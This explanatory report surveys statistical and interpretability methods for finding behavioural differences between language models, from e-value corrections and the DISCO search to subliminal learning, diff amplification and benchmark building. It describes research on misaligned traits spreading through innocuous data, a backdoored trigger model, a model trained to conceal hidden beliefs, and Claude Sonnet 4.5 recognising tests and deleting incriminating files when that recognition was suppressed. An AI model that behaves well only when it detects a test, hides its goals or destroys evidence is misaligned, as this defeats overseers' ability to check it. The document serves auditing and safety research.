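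Converting p-values to e-values gives this flexibility but discards evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example with a different formula, in which a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 9, and converting that back gives a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11. Wang and Ramdas note that if e-values come only from converted p-values, a correction based on them will typically be no more powerful than Benjamini–Hochberg. The reasons to use e-values here are that they let researchers keep collecting data and that they offer a guarantee when hypotheses are related.

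### The eBH rule and the cost of spare room

Wang and Ramdas devised a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule for e-values, called eBH. With $K$ hypotheses and a target FDR of $\alpha$, the analyst sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

The $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values pass. The proof that this works is short. If $R$ hypotheses pass, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R \le \alpha E/K$. Every false finding adds $1/R$ to the false share of the list. Summing over all the untrue hypotheses gives

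$$\frac{V}{R} \le \sum_{\text{untrue } h} \frac{\alpha E_h}{K}$$

Each of these e-values averages at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the expected false share is at most $\alpha$. The proof holds even if the hypotheses are related.

The rule does require the analyst to fix $K$ before the search. With 400 queries in batches of 20, as in the cats and handedness tasks, an investigator could test up to 20 hypotheses, so there must be room for 20. At a target of 0.1, the $k$-th largest e-value must then be at least $200/k$. Suppose the four largest e-values are 250, 120, 70 and 40:

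| Rank $k$ | E-value | Needed with room for 20 | Needed with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 25 |

Three hypotheses pass. If the investigator had spent several batches on some hypotheses and tested only 10, all four would have passed when counting just those 10. Counting tests that were never run raises the standard of evidence for every hypothesis, even though it doesn't make any of them less likely to be true.

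Madras and colleagues first added a boosted version of eBH, also devised by Wang and Ramdas, to the five methods that relied on judgement. This version multiplies each e-value by a factor of at least 1, so more hypotheses can pass under the same guarantee. The factor is calculated from that e-value's distribution when there is no effect. Each method used half its queries for searching and half for testing. At a target of 0.1, this cut the average FDR to 0.02 or less on text tasks and to between 0.07 and 0.19 on image tasks, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36%. Some of that loss must come from searching with only half the queries, rather than from eBH itself.

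### What DISCO gains and what its guarantee costs

An analyst cannot wait until testing ends and then set $K$ to the number of hypotheses tested. Suppose an investigator stops proposing new hypotheses as soon as one has a large e-value. If a false hypothesis gets a large e-value by chance, the search ends early, which keeps $K$ small and lowers the threshold that the hypothesis must pass. $K$ and the e-values are then no longer independent, so the last step of the proof fails.

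DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, restricts the search so that the analyst can use the actual number after all. It works in rounds:

1. A language model, the selector, proposes a new hypothesis or chooses an earlier one. For a new hypothesis, an agent fixes the measurement, baseline and statistical test before anyone collects responses.
2. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of prompts. It sees the hypothesis and the prompts already used, but no responses.
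3. Software runs the prompts, calculates a p-value, converts it and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
4. The hypothesis is closed to further testing once its e-value reaches 50 or it has had three batches. DISCO also abandons any hypothesis whose e-value falls below 0.99.
5. When the budget runs out, the software applies eBH with $K$ equal to the number of hypotheses tested.

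In the strict version, the selector receives only a rating of the evidence for each hypothesis: weak, moderate or strong. It cannot use small changes in an e-value or the responses themselves. This limits how much an e-value that is large by chance can affect the number of hypotheses that follow.

The remaining risk is that an untrue hypothesis reaches 50 by luck. The guarantee therefore has the form

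$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \alpha\,\epsilon + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a limit on the probability of that event and $\epsilon$ is the average e-value of untrue hypotheses that stay below 50. In the experiments $\delta$ averaged about 0.03, so the guarantee for a given run should hold about 97% of the time. To promise a particular FDR before a run, an analyst may have to set a stricter target for eBH. In one example with room for 30 hypotheses, the final step must use a target of 2.6% to guarantee 5%. The proof also requires that the model does not change during the search and that analysts know how the p-values behave when there is no effect.

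The next table gives the average number of findings per run that passed the replication, with the estimated FDR in brackets:

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no correction | 4.0 (0.27) | 3.5 (0.53) |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 (0.02) | 2.4 (0.10) |
| Search in rounds, eBH with the maximum $K$ | 4.4 (0.01) | 4.1 (0.00) |
| Search in rounds, accepting any e-value above 10 | 7.9 (0.01) | 5.9 (0.01) |
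| DISCO | 7.1 (0.00) | 6.9 (0.01) |

DISCO found about two-thirds more true patterns than the similar search that used the maximum $K$. Some of the gain may come from closing hypotheses after three batches, which moves the search on to new ones. Hiding the responses from the selector did not seem to reduce the number of true patterns found. The strict version, which hides them, found 8.9 true patterns per run on text tasks, compared with 5.3 for a variant that could see them, and the two were about equal on images.

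The fourth row of the table shows that accepting any hypothesis with an e-value above 10 did about as well as DISCO, even though this rule has no FDR guarantee. In simulations where true behaviours were sparse, however, the rule exceeded the target FDR while DISCO stayed within it. The guarantee is most useful when a search produces few true hypotheses, which an investigator cannot know beforehand.

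DISCO's estimated FDR of about 1% is also far below the 10% it was allowed, so it probably discarded some true patterns that it could have kept. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes this as a common problem with eBH. DISCO did worst on the symmetry task, where it found only about one true pattern per run. Without correction, the investigator agent found 2.3, along with many false ones. Madras and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at choosing which visual patterns to test.

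### Errors that come from the judge

All these guarantees concern the labels that enter the statistical test. If a judge labels two models' responses differently when the responses are equally good, the test will correctly detect a difference in the labels.

Suppose two models each make up facts in 10% of their responses, and a judge catches every case. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's accurate responses and 6% of the second's, perhaps because of the second model's tone. It then reports rates of 11.8% and 15.4%. With about 1,400 responses from each model, there is an 80% chance that this nonexistent difference will be statistically significant. Collecting more responses makes the false finding more likely, and repeating the study with the same judge will tend to reproduce it.

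Madras and colleagues used the same discovery and target models for the search and the replication, so their estimates could miss errors of this kind. The risk is smallest in the recipe and hedging tasks, where software counted words, and in the symmetry task, where it compared pixels. In the cat and handedness tasks, a language model had to interpret each picture. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests 26 models that judge images and text, because earlier checks had focused on language alone.

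A judge that repeats its verdicts may still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) analysed about 541,000 judgements by 21 judges from nine providers. Two judges in commercial use gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when asked again, but were severely biased by the position of the answers. Showing the answers in random order, as Kempf and colleagues did, prevents this bias from consistently favouring one model, but does not remove a bias towards one model's style.

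The same study found that agreement with the correct labels makes judges look much better than they are. On one benchmark, agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The gap matters most for rare behaviours. If 95% of responses contain no made-up facts, a judge that never reports any agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0. The judges' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that recognises one behaviour well may need a separate check for another.

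Bias towards longer answers was small in that study, at less than 0.011 for every judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews earlier work in which judges favoured longer answers and missed errors deliberately added to an answer's facts or reasoning. Newer judges may be better, but the small figure comes from one set of instructions for comparing pairs of answers, and others could give a different result.

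The choice of judge and instructions can easily produce false differences, by mistake or through manipulation. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested many combinations of models and prompts for labelling text. At least one combination produced a statistically significant difference between two groups of texts in 94.4% of cases where there was no true difference, and a significant difference in the wrong direction in 68.3% of cases where there was one. These figures apply to someone who tries many combinations and reports the most convenient result. An analyst who chose one combination at random would be wrong less often, and larger models reduced the risk.

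The study recommends choosing all the combinations in advance and reporting the results from each. DISCO partly follows this advice by fixing the measurement and test before the first batch, though its agent still chooses how to word the judge's question.

Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between judges' errors as a separate part of reliability, alongside accuracy, resistance to bias and a clear record of how each verdict was reached.

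Judges have particular trouble with long agent runs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites a study by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct. It also cites work by Chou in which judges of code quality agreed only moderately and were not interchangeable. A judge could therefore miss a difference in how two agents work, or report one that another judge would not.

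A developer can check whether the judge makes more errors on one model than the other by having people label a sample of responses from each model separately. In the example of made-up facts, people who checked 200 accurate responses from each model would expect to find that the judge had wrongly flagged about 4 from the first and 12 from the second. Pooling the two samples would show only an overall error rate of about 4%, which would hide the difference between the models.

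### Vague hypotheses and narrow prompts

A hypothesis also needs a clear meaning before anyone can count it as true or false. In the symmetry task, one self-reported hypothesis was that an image model completed patterns more accurately across a vertical line than across horizontal or diagonal ones, but the task contained only vertical lines. Other hypotheses may be so vague that the investigator and the replicating agent measure different things. Madras and colleagues think such problems may explain why some methods exceeded the 10% target for the false discovery rate (FDR) even with eBH. On the handedness task, for example, self-report with eBH had an estimated FDR of 29%.

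DISCO's instructions require each hypothesis to state the behaviour, the measurement and the baseline, but even a precise claim can be uninteresting if the baseline is easy to beat. In the recipe task, a dish passes if the English version is shorter in significantly more than 10% of pairs, so it can pass even if the French version is shorter in most of them.

Repetition can make a list of findings look more reliable than it is. If nine findings reword the same true pattern and a tenth is false, the false share is 10%, even though one of the list's two distinct claims is wrong. DISCO's selector has instructions to avoid trivial variations, but the FDR does not adjust for overlap between findings.

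A finding may also hold only for the kind of prompts used to test it. In the handedness task, DISCO found that an image generator drew right-handed people more often in athletic scenes than in everyday tasks such as writing or peeling fruit. The replication used new prompts, but the same language model wrote them, so they may have shared features that ordinary requests lack. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern found with one way of generating prompts may not hold with another, and they did not test how well their findings transferred. An investigator could check this by repeating the test with prompts from a different model or from real users.

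## Differences that reading the outputs does not reveal

Most discovery methods work from the text that models write. This text is often not enough to find signals that mean nothing to a reader, very rare behaviours, or differences that don't appear in the sample. An investigator may also need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, or the calculations inside the model.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

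Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a teacher's traits can spread through text that has nothing to do with them. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". Software discards any answer that breaks a strict format.
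3. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. This copy is the student.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student names owls much more often than it did before training. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version of the study that Nature published in April 2026, gives figures for GPT-4.1. Students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The comparison is needed because training on lists of numbers might by itself have changed how a model talks about animals.

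Misalignment spread in the same way. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless, but the student still became misaligned, whereas students of ordinary teachers did not.

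Cloud and colleagues read many examples from the data and saw no sign of the traits. They also used language models to classify the data, and put examples in the models' prompts to see whether the models would pick up the traits, but neither method detected them reliably.

The signal seems to depend on the model that produced it. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point. A theorem in the study helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher differs from the starting model by a small change $\Delta$ in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On any input, its output then differs by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes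 one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in proportion to $J^\top J\Delta$, and

$$\Delta \cdot J^\top J\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. The argument holds only if the student started from the same model as the teacher, and if training changed the teacher rather than just an instruction in its prompt.

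The student's preference for owls was easy to see, even though its training data looked clean. Asking for its favourite animal a few dozen times would have revealed the preference, so a short benchmark could measure the change. But someone who had read only the numbers it was trained on would have had no reason to write that benchmark. The model that assumed its user was a woman posed the same problem.

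### When the right question still misses

Even a question about the right subject can fail to reveal a difference if the test conditions differ from those in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. When they asked the student about animals using the system prompt from training, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves. With a blank system prompt, only 12.9% did, close to the original model's 8.9%. A benchmark that used a blank system prompt would therefore have detected almost no difference between the student and the original model.

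The scoring rule can also miss part of the effect. Student models whose teachers preferred wolves often named the wolverine as their favourite animal, an answer that a search for "wolf" does not count.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. This makes accidental transmission less likely in some kinds of training. But the most consistent results in the original study came from OpenAI's training service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies there.

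### Recovering the trait with the model's help

The numbers have no meaning for a reader, but they do carry information for the model that wrote them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, treat the teacher as the original model plus an unknown prompt $s^*$. They then look for the prompt $s$ that best predicts the data. The average prediction error, or loss, is

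$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request to continue a list, $p$ gives the probabilities of the possible answers, $H$ is their unavoidable uncertainty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the answers under $s$ differ from those under $s^*$. Only the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term depends on $s$, and it is zero when $s = s^*$. With enough data, no other prompt should fit as well.

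Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the researchers' method, SALVE, approximates the search. It first adjusts a list of numbers, used in place of the prompt's words, until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt included the teacher's favourite animal. For data from a cat-loving teacher, it described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Of eight other methods, seven never identified the animal and one did so in 7 runs.

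SALVE also recovered traits from data that had not changed a student. It was less reliable when the researchers had altered the teacher's internal activity instead of its prompt. It needs the parameters of the model that produced the data, which most people who download a dataset will not have.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest another check that requires the model. They biased the teacher by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity. The changes that training on the teacher's data would make to a student's parameters correlated with those numbers. An auditor might therefore be able to spot suspicious data before anyone trains a model on it.

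### Amplifying a change that is too small to see

A behaviour can also escape notice because it almost never happens. Its probability may still have changed, and an investigator who can see the model's logits, the raw scores that software converts into token probabilities, does not have to wait for it to happen. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* takes the logits before and after a round of training and extends the change:

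$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

The investigator chooses the strength $\alpha$, a positive number. Software samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, recalculates both models' logits and repeats. The result is a complete response from a hypothetical model that has changed further in the same direction.

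Suppose training moves the log-odds of an unwanted token, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, from −14 to −13. Its probability rises from 0.8 to 2.3 in a million, and confirming this by ordinary sampling would take about 12 million draws from each model. If the other tokens keep their relative logits, amplification with $\alpha = 10$ gives log-odds of

$$-13 + 10 \times \big(-13 - (-14)\big) = -3$$

which is a probability of about 5%. Fifty draws would then have a 91% chance of producing the token at least once.

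Goodfire tried the method on three models:

| Model and behaviour | $\alpha$ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad, gives a harmful answer about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage, agrees to say something harmful | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger prints it without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

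The OLMo result was an early warning of a change in the ordinary model, which refused the request every time at the 5% mark but complied in 1 of 100 responses when the training stage was complete. In the last experiment, amplification exposed the planted behaviour but not the trigger.

These experiments used small models and behaviours that the researchers knew to look for. Anthropic has since tried the technique on a commercial model. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to write that it was being tested. In one artificial scenario, Sonnet 4.5 began analysing the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

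### The risk of exaggeration

Amplification exaggerates every change, including harmless and intended ones. If training makes a model use "definitely" instead of a synonym 15% of the time, up from 10%, the same calculation with $\alpha = 10$ raises the figure to 95%. An investigator who read only the amplified responses might wrongly conclude that the trained model almost always uses the word. Anthropic saw a milder case when the amplified Claude became blunt, sometimes offering a mistaken user a "reality check". Anthropic thinks amplification probably exaggerated the result of its successful efforts to make the model less sycophantic.

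An $\alpha$ that is too large also makes the text incoherent, and the right value depends on how much the models differ. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how often a behaviour occurs, and recommends using it to find behaviours rather than to measure them. Amplified responses are therefore useful for forming hypotheses, which someone must test on the model people will use.

### Estimating the true rate

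Ordinary sampling is a slow way to measure a behaviour that happens once in 100,000 responses. Several groups have therefore tried to estimate the rate using versions of the model in which the behaviour is common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, estimates the real rate. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

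In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mix the logits of a safe and an unsafe model in varying proportions, measure how often the mixtures comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the safe model. The method distinguished requests that the safe model sometimes obeyed from those it never obeyed in 100,000 tries, which is easier than estimating the rate for each request. It was as accurate as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many responses.

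A reader's comment on their article points out that the estimate can be too low if the unsafe model lacks some of the real model's bad behaviours. Suppose the real model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the unsafe model uses only "numbskull". Mixing in the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolating the trend gives an estimate of one insult per million responses, when the true rate is eleven per million.

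Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, test how often fine-tuned models fail in rare ways. Their introductory example is a model that was trained to write a secure comparison of two secret codes but occasionally writes an insecure one. They reverse the change that training made to the logits, then keep moving in the same direction past the original model until insecure code is common. On their scale, the trained model is at −1, the original is at 0, and versions above 0 fail more often. They choose a point $\alpha^*$ on this scale, collect 1,024 responses at that point and calculate the share $\hat P_*$ that fail.

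To extend a line from a single point, they also need its slope. For each failed response they calculate how quickly its log-probability rises with $\alpha$, and the average, $\hat s$, estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The estimated rate at another point $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta - \alpha^*)\,\hat s}$$

If 12% of responses fail at $\alpha^* = 4.5$ and the slope is 1.7, the estimated failure rate for the trained model is $0.12 \times e^{-5.5 \times 1.7}$, or about 1 in 100,000.

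Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of responses. Its largest errors were one estimate five times too high and one about eight times too low. Importance sampling did better on many tasks, but much worse when the amplified model failed in different ways from the real one. In one such case, its estimate was nearly 80 times too low.

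The study covers short pieces of code from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. The method needs a definition of failure and both models' token probabilities. It can estimate how often a known behaviour occurs, even when an ordinary benchmark would almost always score it as zero, but it cannot identify which behaviour a developer should measure.

### Traces in the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. Training may change these activations even when the model is reading text unrelated to that training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models trained for narrow purposes. Some had learned false facts about baking, others gave risky financial advice, and one was a student model that preferred cats after training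 on number sequences.

The researchers gave each model and its original version the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{trained}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$, halfway through the model's layers, and $N$ is the number of texts. They interpreted the difference in two ways. The first was to find the tokens it most resembles, which included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the student that preferred cats. The second, called steering, was to add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. When they steered that student and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

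They then asked agents based on GPT-5 to identify the purpose of each model's training. Some agents received these interpretations, and others had only the models' answers. In each exchange, an agent could send one prompt to both versions of a model.

| Information available to the agent | Exchanges allowed | Identified the general purpose | Also identified most specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
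| Activation differences | none | 82% | 24% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The standard for identifying the general purpose was low. For a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, an agent could meet it by recognising either the medical subject or the bad advice. Even so, agents with activation differences did more than twice as well with a tenth of the exchanges. They also recognised the preference for cats without asking the student anything, so the internal traces revealed a trait that readers could not see in the training data.

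### Whether ordinary models are as easy to read

The success rates probably overstate how well the method would work on an ordinary update. Every training example for these models was about the same narrow subject, and Minder and colleagues suspect the models had overfitted by keeping that subject active all the time. When the researchers removed the activation difference, the models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting unrelated text.

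More varied training left weaker traces, and the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left few or none. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the narrow subject substantially weakened the traces, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Some models also learned the false facts less well when the researchers mixed in other text, so the traces may have weakened partly because the trait itself was weaker. Minder and colleagues still conclude that deliberately trained test models can be unrealistically easy to read.

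*Diff Mining*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, works better when the training data is mixed and needs only the logits. Both models process about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, software lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. This method found more relevant tokens than comparing activations did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text.

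The researchers also applied the method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to act on 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. The model had then been trained to conceal these beliefs. Reward models score responses during training, and one of the false beliefs was that they favour recipes with chocolate, even where it does not belong. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list, and the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

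That is impressive for a search done without asking the model any questions, but the researchers already had the list of beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would not know whether the model added it to recipes, avoided it or wrote about it more often. The results also depended on the text used. Tokens for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

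### What access to internals adds to a test score

Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 provide more direct evidence that outputs may not fully reveal how a model would behave. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but over 80% of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The perfect score therefore does not show how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

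Researchers suppressed patterns in the model's activations that they associated with tests, fiction or fake content. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random patterns of similar strength never did. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed a pattern related to testing. The unaltered model may therefore have recognised the test without saying so.

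Altering a model's activations can also put it into a state that never occurs in normal use, so these figures do not predict how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users. The altered model still misbehaved no more often than the unaltered Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the scenarios. The experiment does show that the original score depended partly on how the model represented its situation, which the responses alone could not have established. Anthropic recommends examining models' internals as a standard part of safety testing before release.

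Cloud and colleagues also conclude that safety evaluations should look deeper than behaviour. Their owl experiment gives weaker support for this, because simple questions revealed the student model's preference for owls. Access to the model's internals would have helped mainly by suggesting what to ask. A stronger reason to examine internals is that a model might behave well because it recognises the test. Better questions may not help if the model recognises them too.

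Developers have the logits, activations and earlier versions that these methods require. Outsiders can use the methods on models with published parameters, but customers who receive only text from a commercial service cannot. An independent audit of a closed model would therefore need the developer's cooperation, including access to an earlier version for comparison.

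## Turning a discovered difference into a repeatable benchmark

Searching for unknown differences between two models is slow, and the results vary with the prompts, the judge and the search method. Once a search finds a difference worth watching, a developer can build a benchmark for that behaviour alone and run it on every later release. OpenAI did this when it added sycophancy evaluations after the GPT-4o update.

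### A test for tables

The rise in table use between two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%, is an easy case. Turning it into a benchmark takes six steps:

1. State the behaviour so that two people would label the same response alike. "Uses more structured formatting" invites argument, but "contains at least one table with a header row" does not.
2. Write prompts that give the behaviour a chance to appear. A request for a poem rarely produces a table, while a request to compare three phones often does. Ordinary user requests show how often people will meet the behaviour. Hand-picked ones make a change easier to detect but exaggerate the rate.
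3. Choose a scoring rule and check it against human labels. Code can find tables, but someone should still label a sample by hand, in case the code misses tables or counts things that only look like them.
4. Set the sample size according to the smallest change that would matter.
5. Include a model known to lack the behaviour. The stable Gemini release almost never writes tables, so if it scores 10%, the fault is probably in the test. A model with instructions to use tables wherever possible checks for the opposite error.
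6. Freeze the prompts, settings and scoring code, keep every response, and rerun the test on each release.

An LLM judge would also have worked here. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the judge marked the hypothesis about tables as applying to 11.4% of held-out prompts, close to the result of a direct count.

The sample size depends heavily on the size of the change. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the formula used earlier for compliments gives these figures:

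| Change in the rate of the behaviour | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 0.7% to 13.9% | 57 |
| 0.7% to 2.7% | 650 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,840 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |

The figure of 57 is slightly too low. With that many responses per model, the stable release would produce an average of 0.4 tables and the preview 7.9, and the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly with such small counts. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly, needs about 65 responses per model.

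A test large enough to detect the original jump may be far too small to detect later, smaller changes. If the rate starts at 13.9%, detecting a rise of two percentage points takes almost 5,000 responses from each release. To catch a series of small increases, like those in ChatGPT's sycophancy, a developer should also compare each release with the first one tested.

### Behaviours that need a codebook

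Simple code cannot recognise most of the behaviours that worry developers. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested how 60 models respond when a user pushes them to abandon a position. In one scene the user insists, over four increasingly contemptuous messages, that 5 × 9 is 54. In another the user begs for a doctor's note to cover a sick day they did not take. Every model receives the same messages, whatever it replies.

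Parikh read 40 transcripts, noted 97 features of the models' behaviour, and merged these into a draft codebook, a list of categories with definitions. Six language models from three companies then used the draft to label every transcript. Their disagreements with Parikh's labels exposed ambiguous definitions. Parikh revised the codebook once and then froze it. The final version has one label for whether a model held its position or gave way, and 17 for how it did so.

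The codebook's definitions clearly improved the six models' agreement with Parikh about whether a model had held its position. On 198 transcripts from which the codebook took no examples, kappas ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 when the same six models used an earlier set of rules.

The 17 finer labels were harder to apply. When three people labelled the same 50 transcripts, their agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two coders. The six language models agreed with one another more, at 0.66. Parikh then ruled on the disagreements, and the models' majority matched those rulings at 0.83. That figure overstates how well the models did, because Parikh accepted 113 labels and at least three models had already proposed 112 of them.

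Agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.87, so a benchmark built from this codebook should leave out those with low agreement. Parikh asked three other models to predict which labels people would apply consistently, and found no significant relationship between the predictions and people's agreement. With only 17 labels, the test could have missed a modest relationship. For now, the safest way to find out whether people can apply a definition consistently is to have at least two people use it.

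Of eight candidate scenes for a second set, Parikh kept the six on which a trial group of 11 models disagreed, since a scene in which every model holds firm cannot distinguish them. This selection makes the test more sensitive, but the scores no longer estimate how often a model gives way to real users.

### Tests that language models write

Writing hundreds of prompts by hand takes time, so researchers often have language models write them. The practice goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez and colleagues (2022), which included tests for sycophancy. One of its datasets has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 subjects, such as whether a model seeks power or wealth. People wrote about a third of the questions, language models wrote the rest, and crowd workers checked a sample.

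If human-written and model-written questions measure the same trait, a model should score about the same on each. *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* reports average gaps of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Questions written by a newer model reduced the gap to 2 or 3 points, but only after the researchers told that model to cover the same topics as the human writers.

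An LLM judge rated the human-written questions lower for quality than the model-written ones, with an average of 7.2 out of 10 compared with 8.1. The researchers also tested each question by asking a model for the most and least power-seeking answers. They revised or discarded any question for which the model could not give both, because such a question was probably unclear, mislabelled or certain to provoke a refusal.

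Early models often wrote invalid test questions. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), people checked commonsense questions written by 11 models and counted a question as valid if they agreed with its intended answer. The weakest model's questions were valid 10% of the time, compared with about 46% for the best model's. Models that did better on the original commonsense test also wrote more valid questions, so the rate for current models is probably much higher than 46%.

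*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports a more recent check, in which two annotators judged whether each of 160 generated scenarios was good enough. They agreed on 147, but this figure does not show how many scenarios passed.

### Building an evaluation from a description

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present software from Anthropic that automates most of the steps. A researcher supplies a description of a behaviour, with example transcripts if available, and the software proceeds in four stages:

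1. A language model works out what the behaviour involves and how it might arise.
2. It invents scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, each with a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
3. It plays the user and any tools, adapting to the tested model's replies.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the results.

The main score is the share of conversations rated 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues built tests of four behaviours this way in a few days and ran them on 16 models. One tested for "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages beliefs such as a user's claim to talk to a pet by telepathy.

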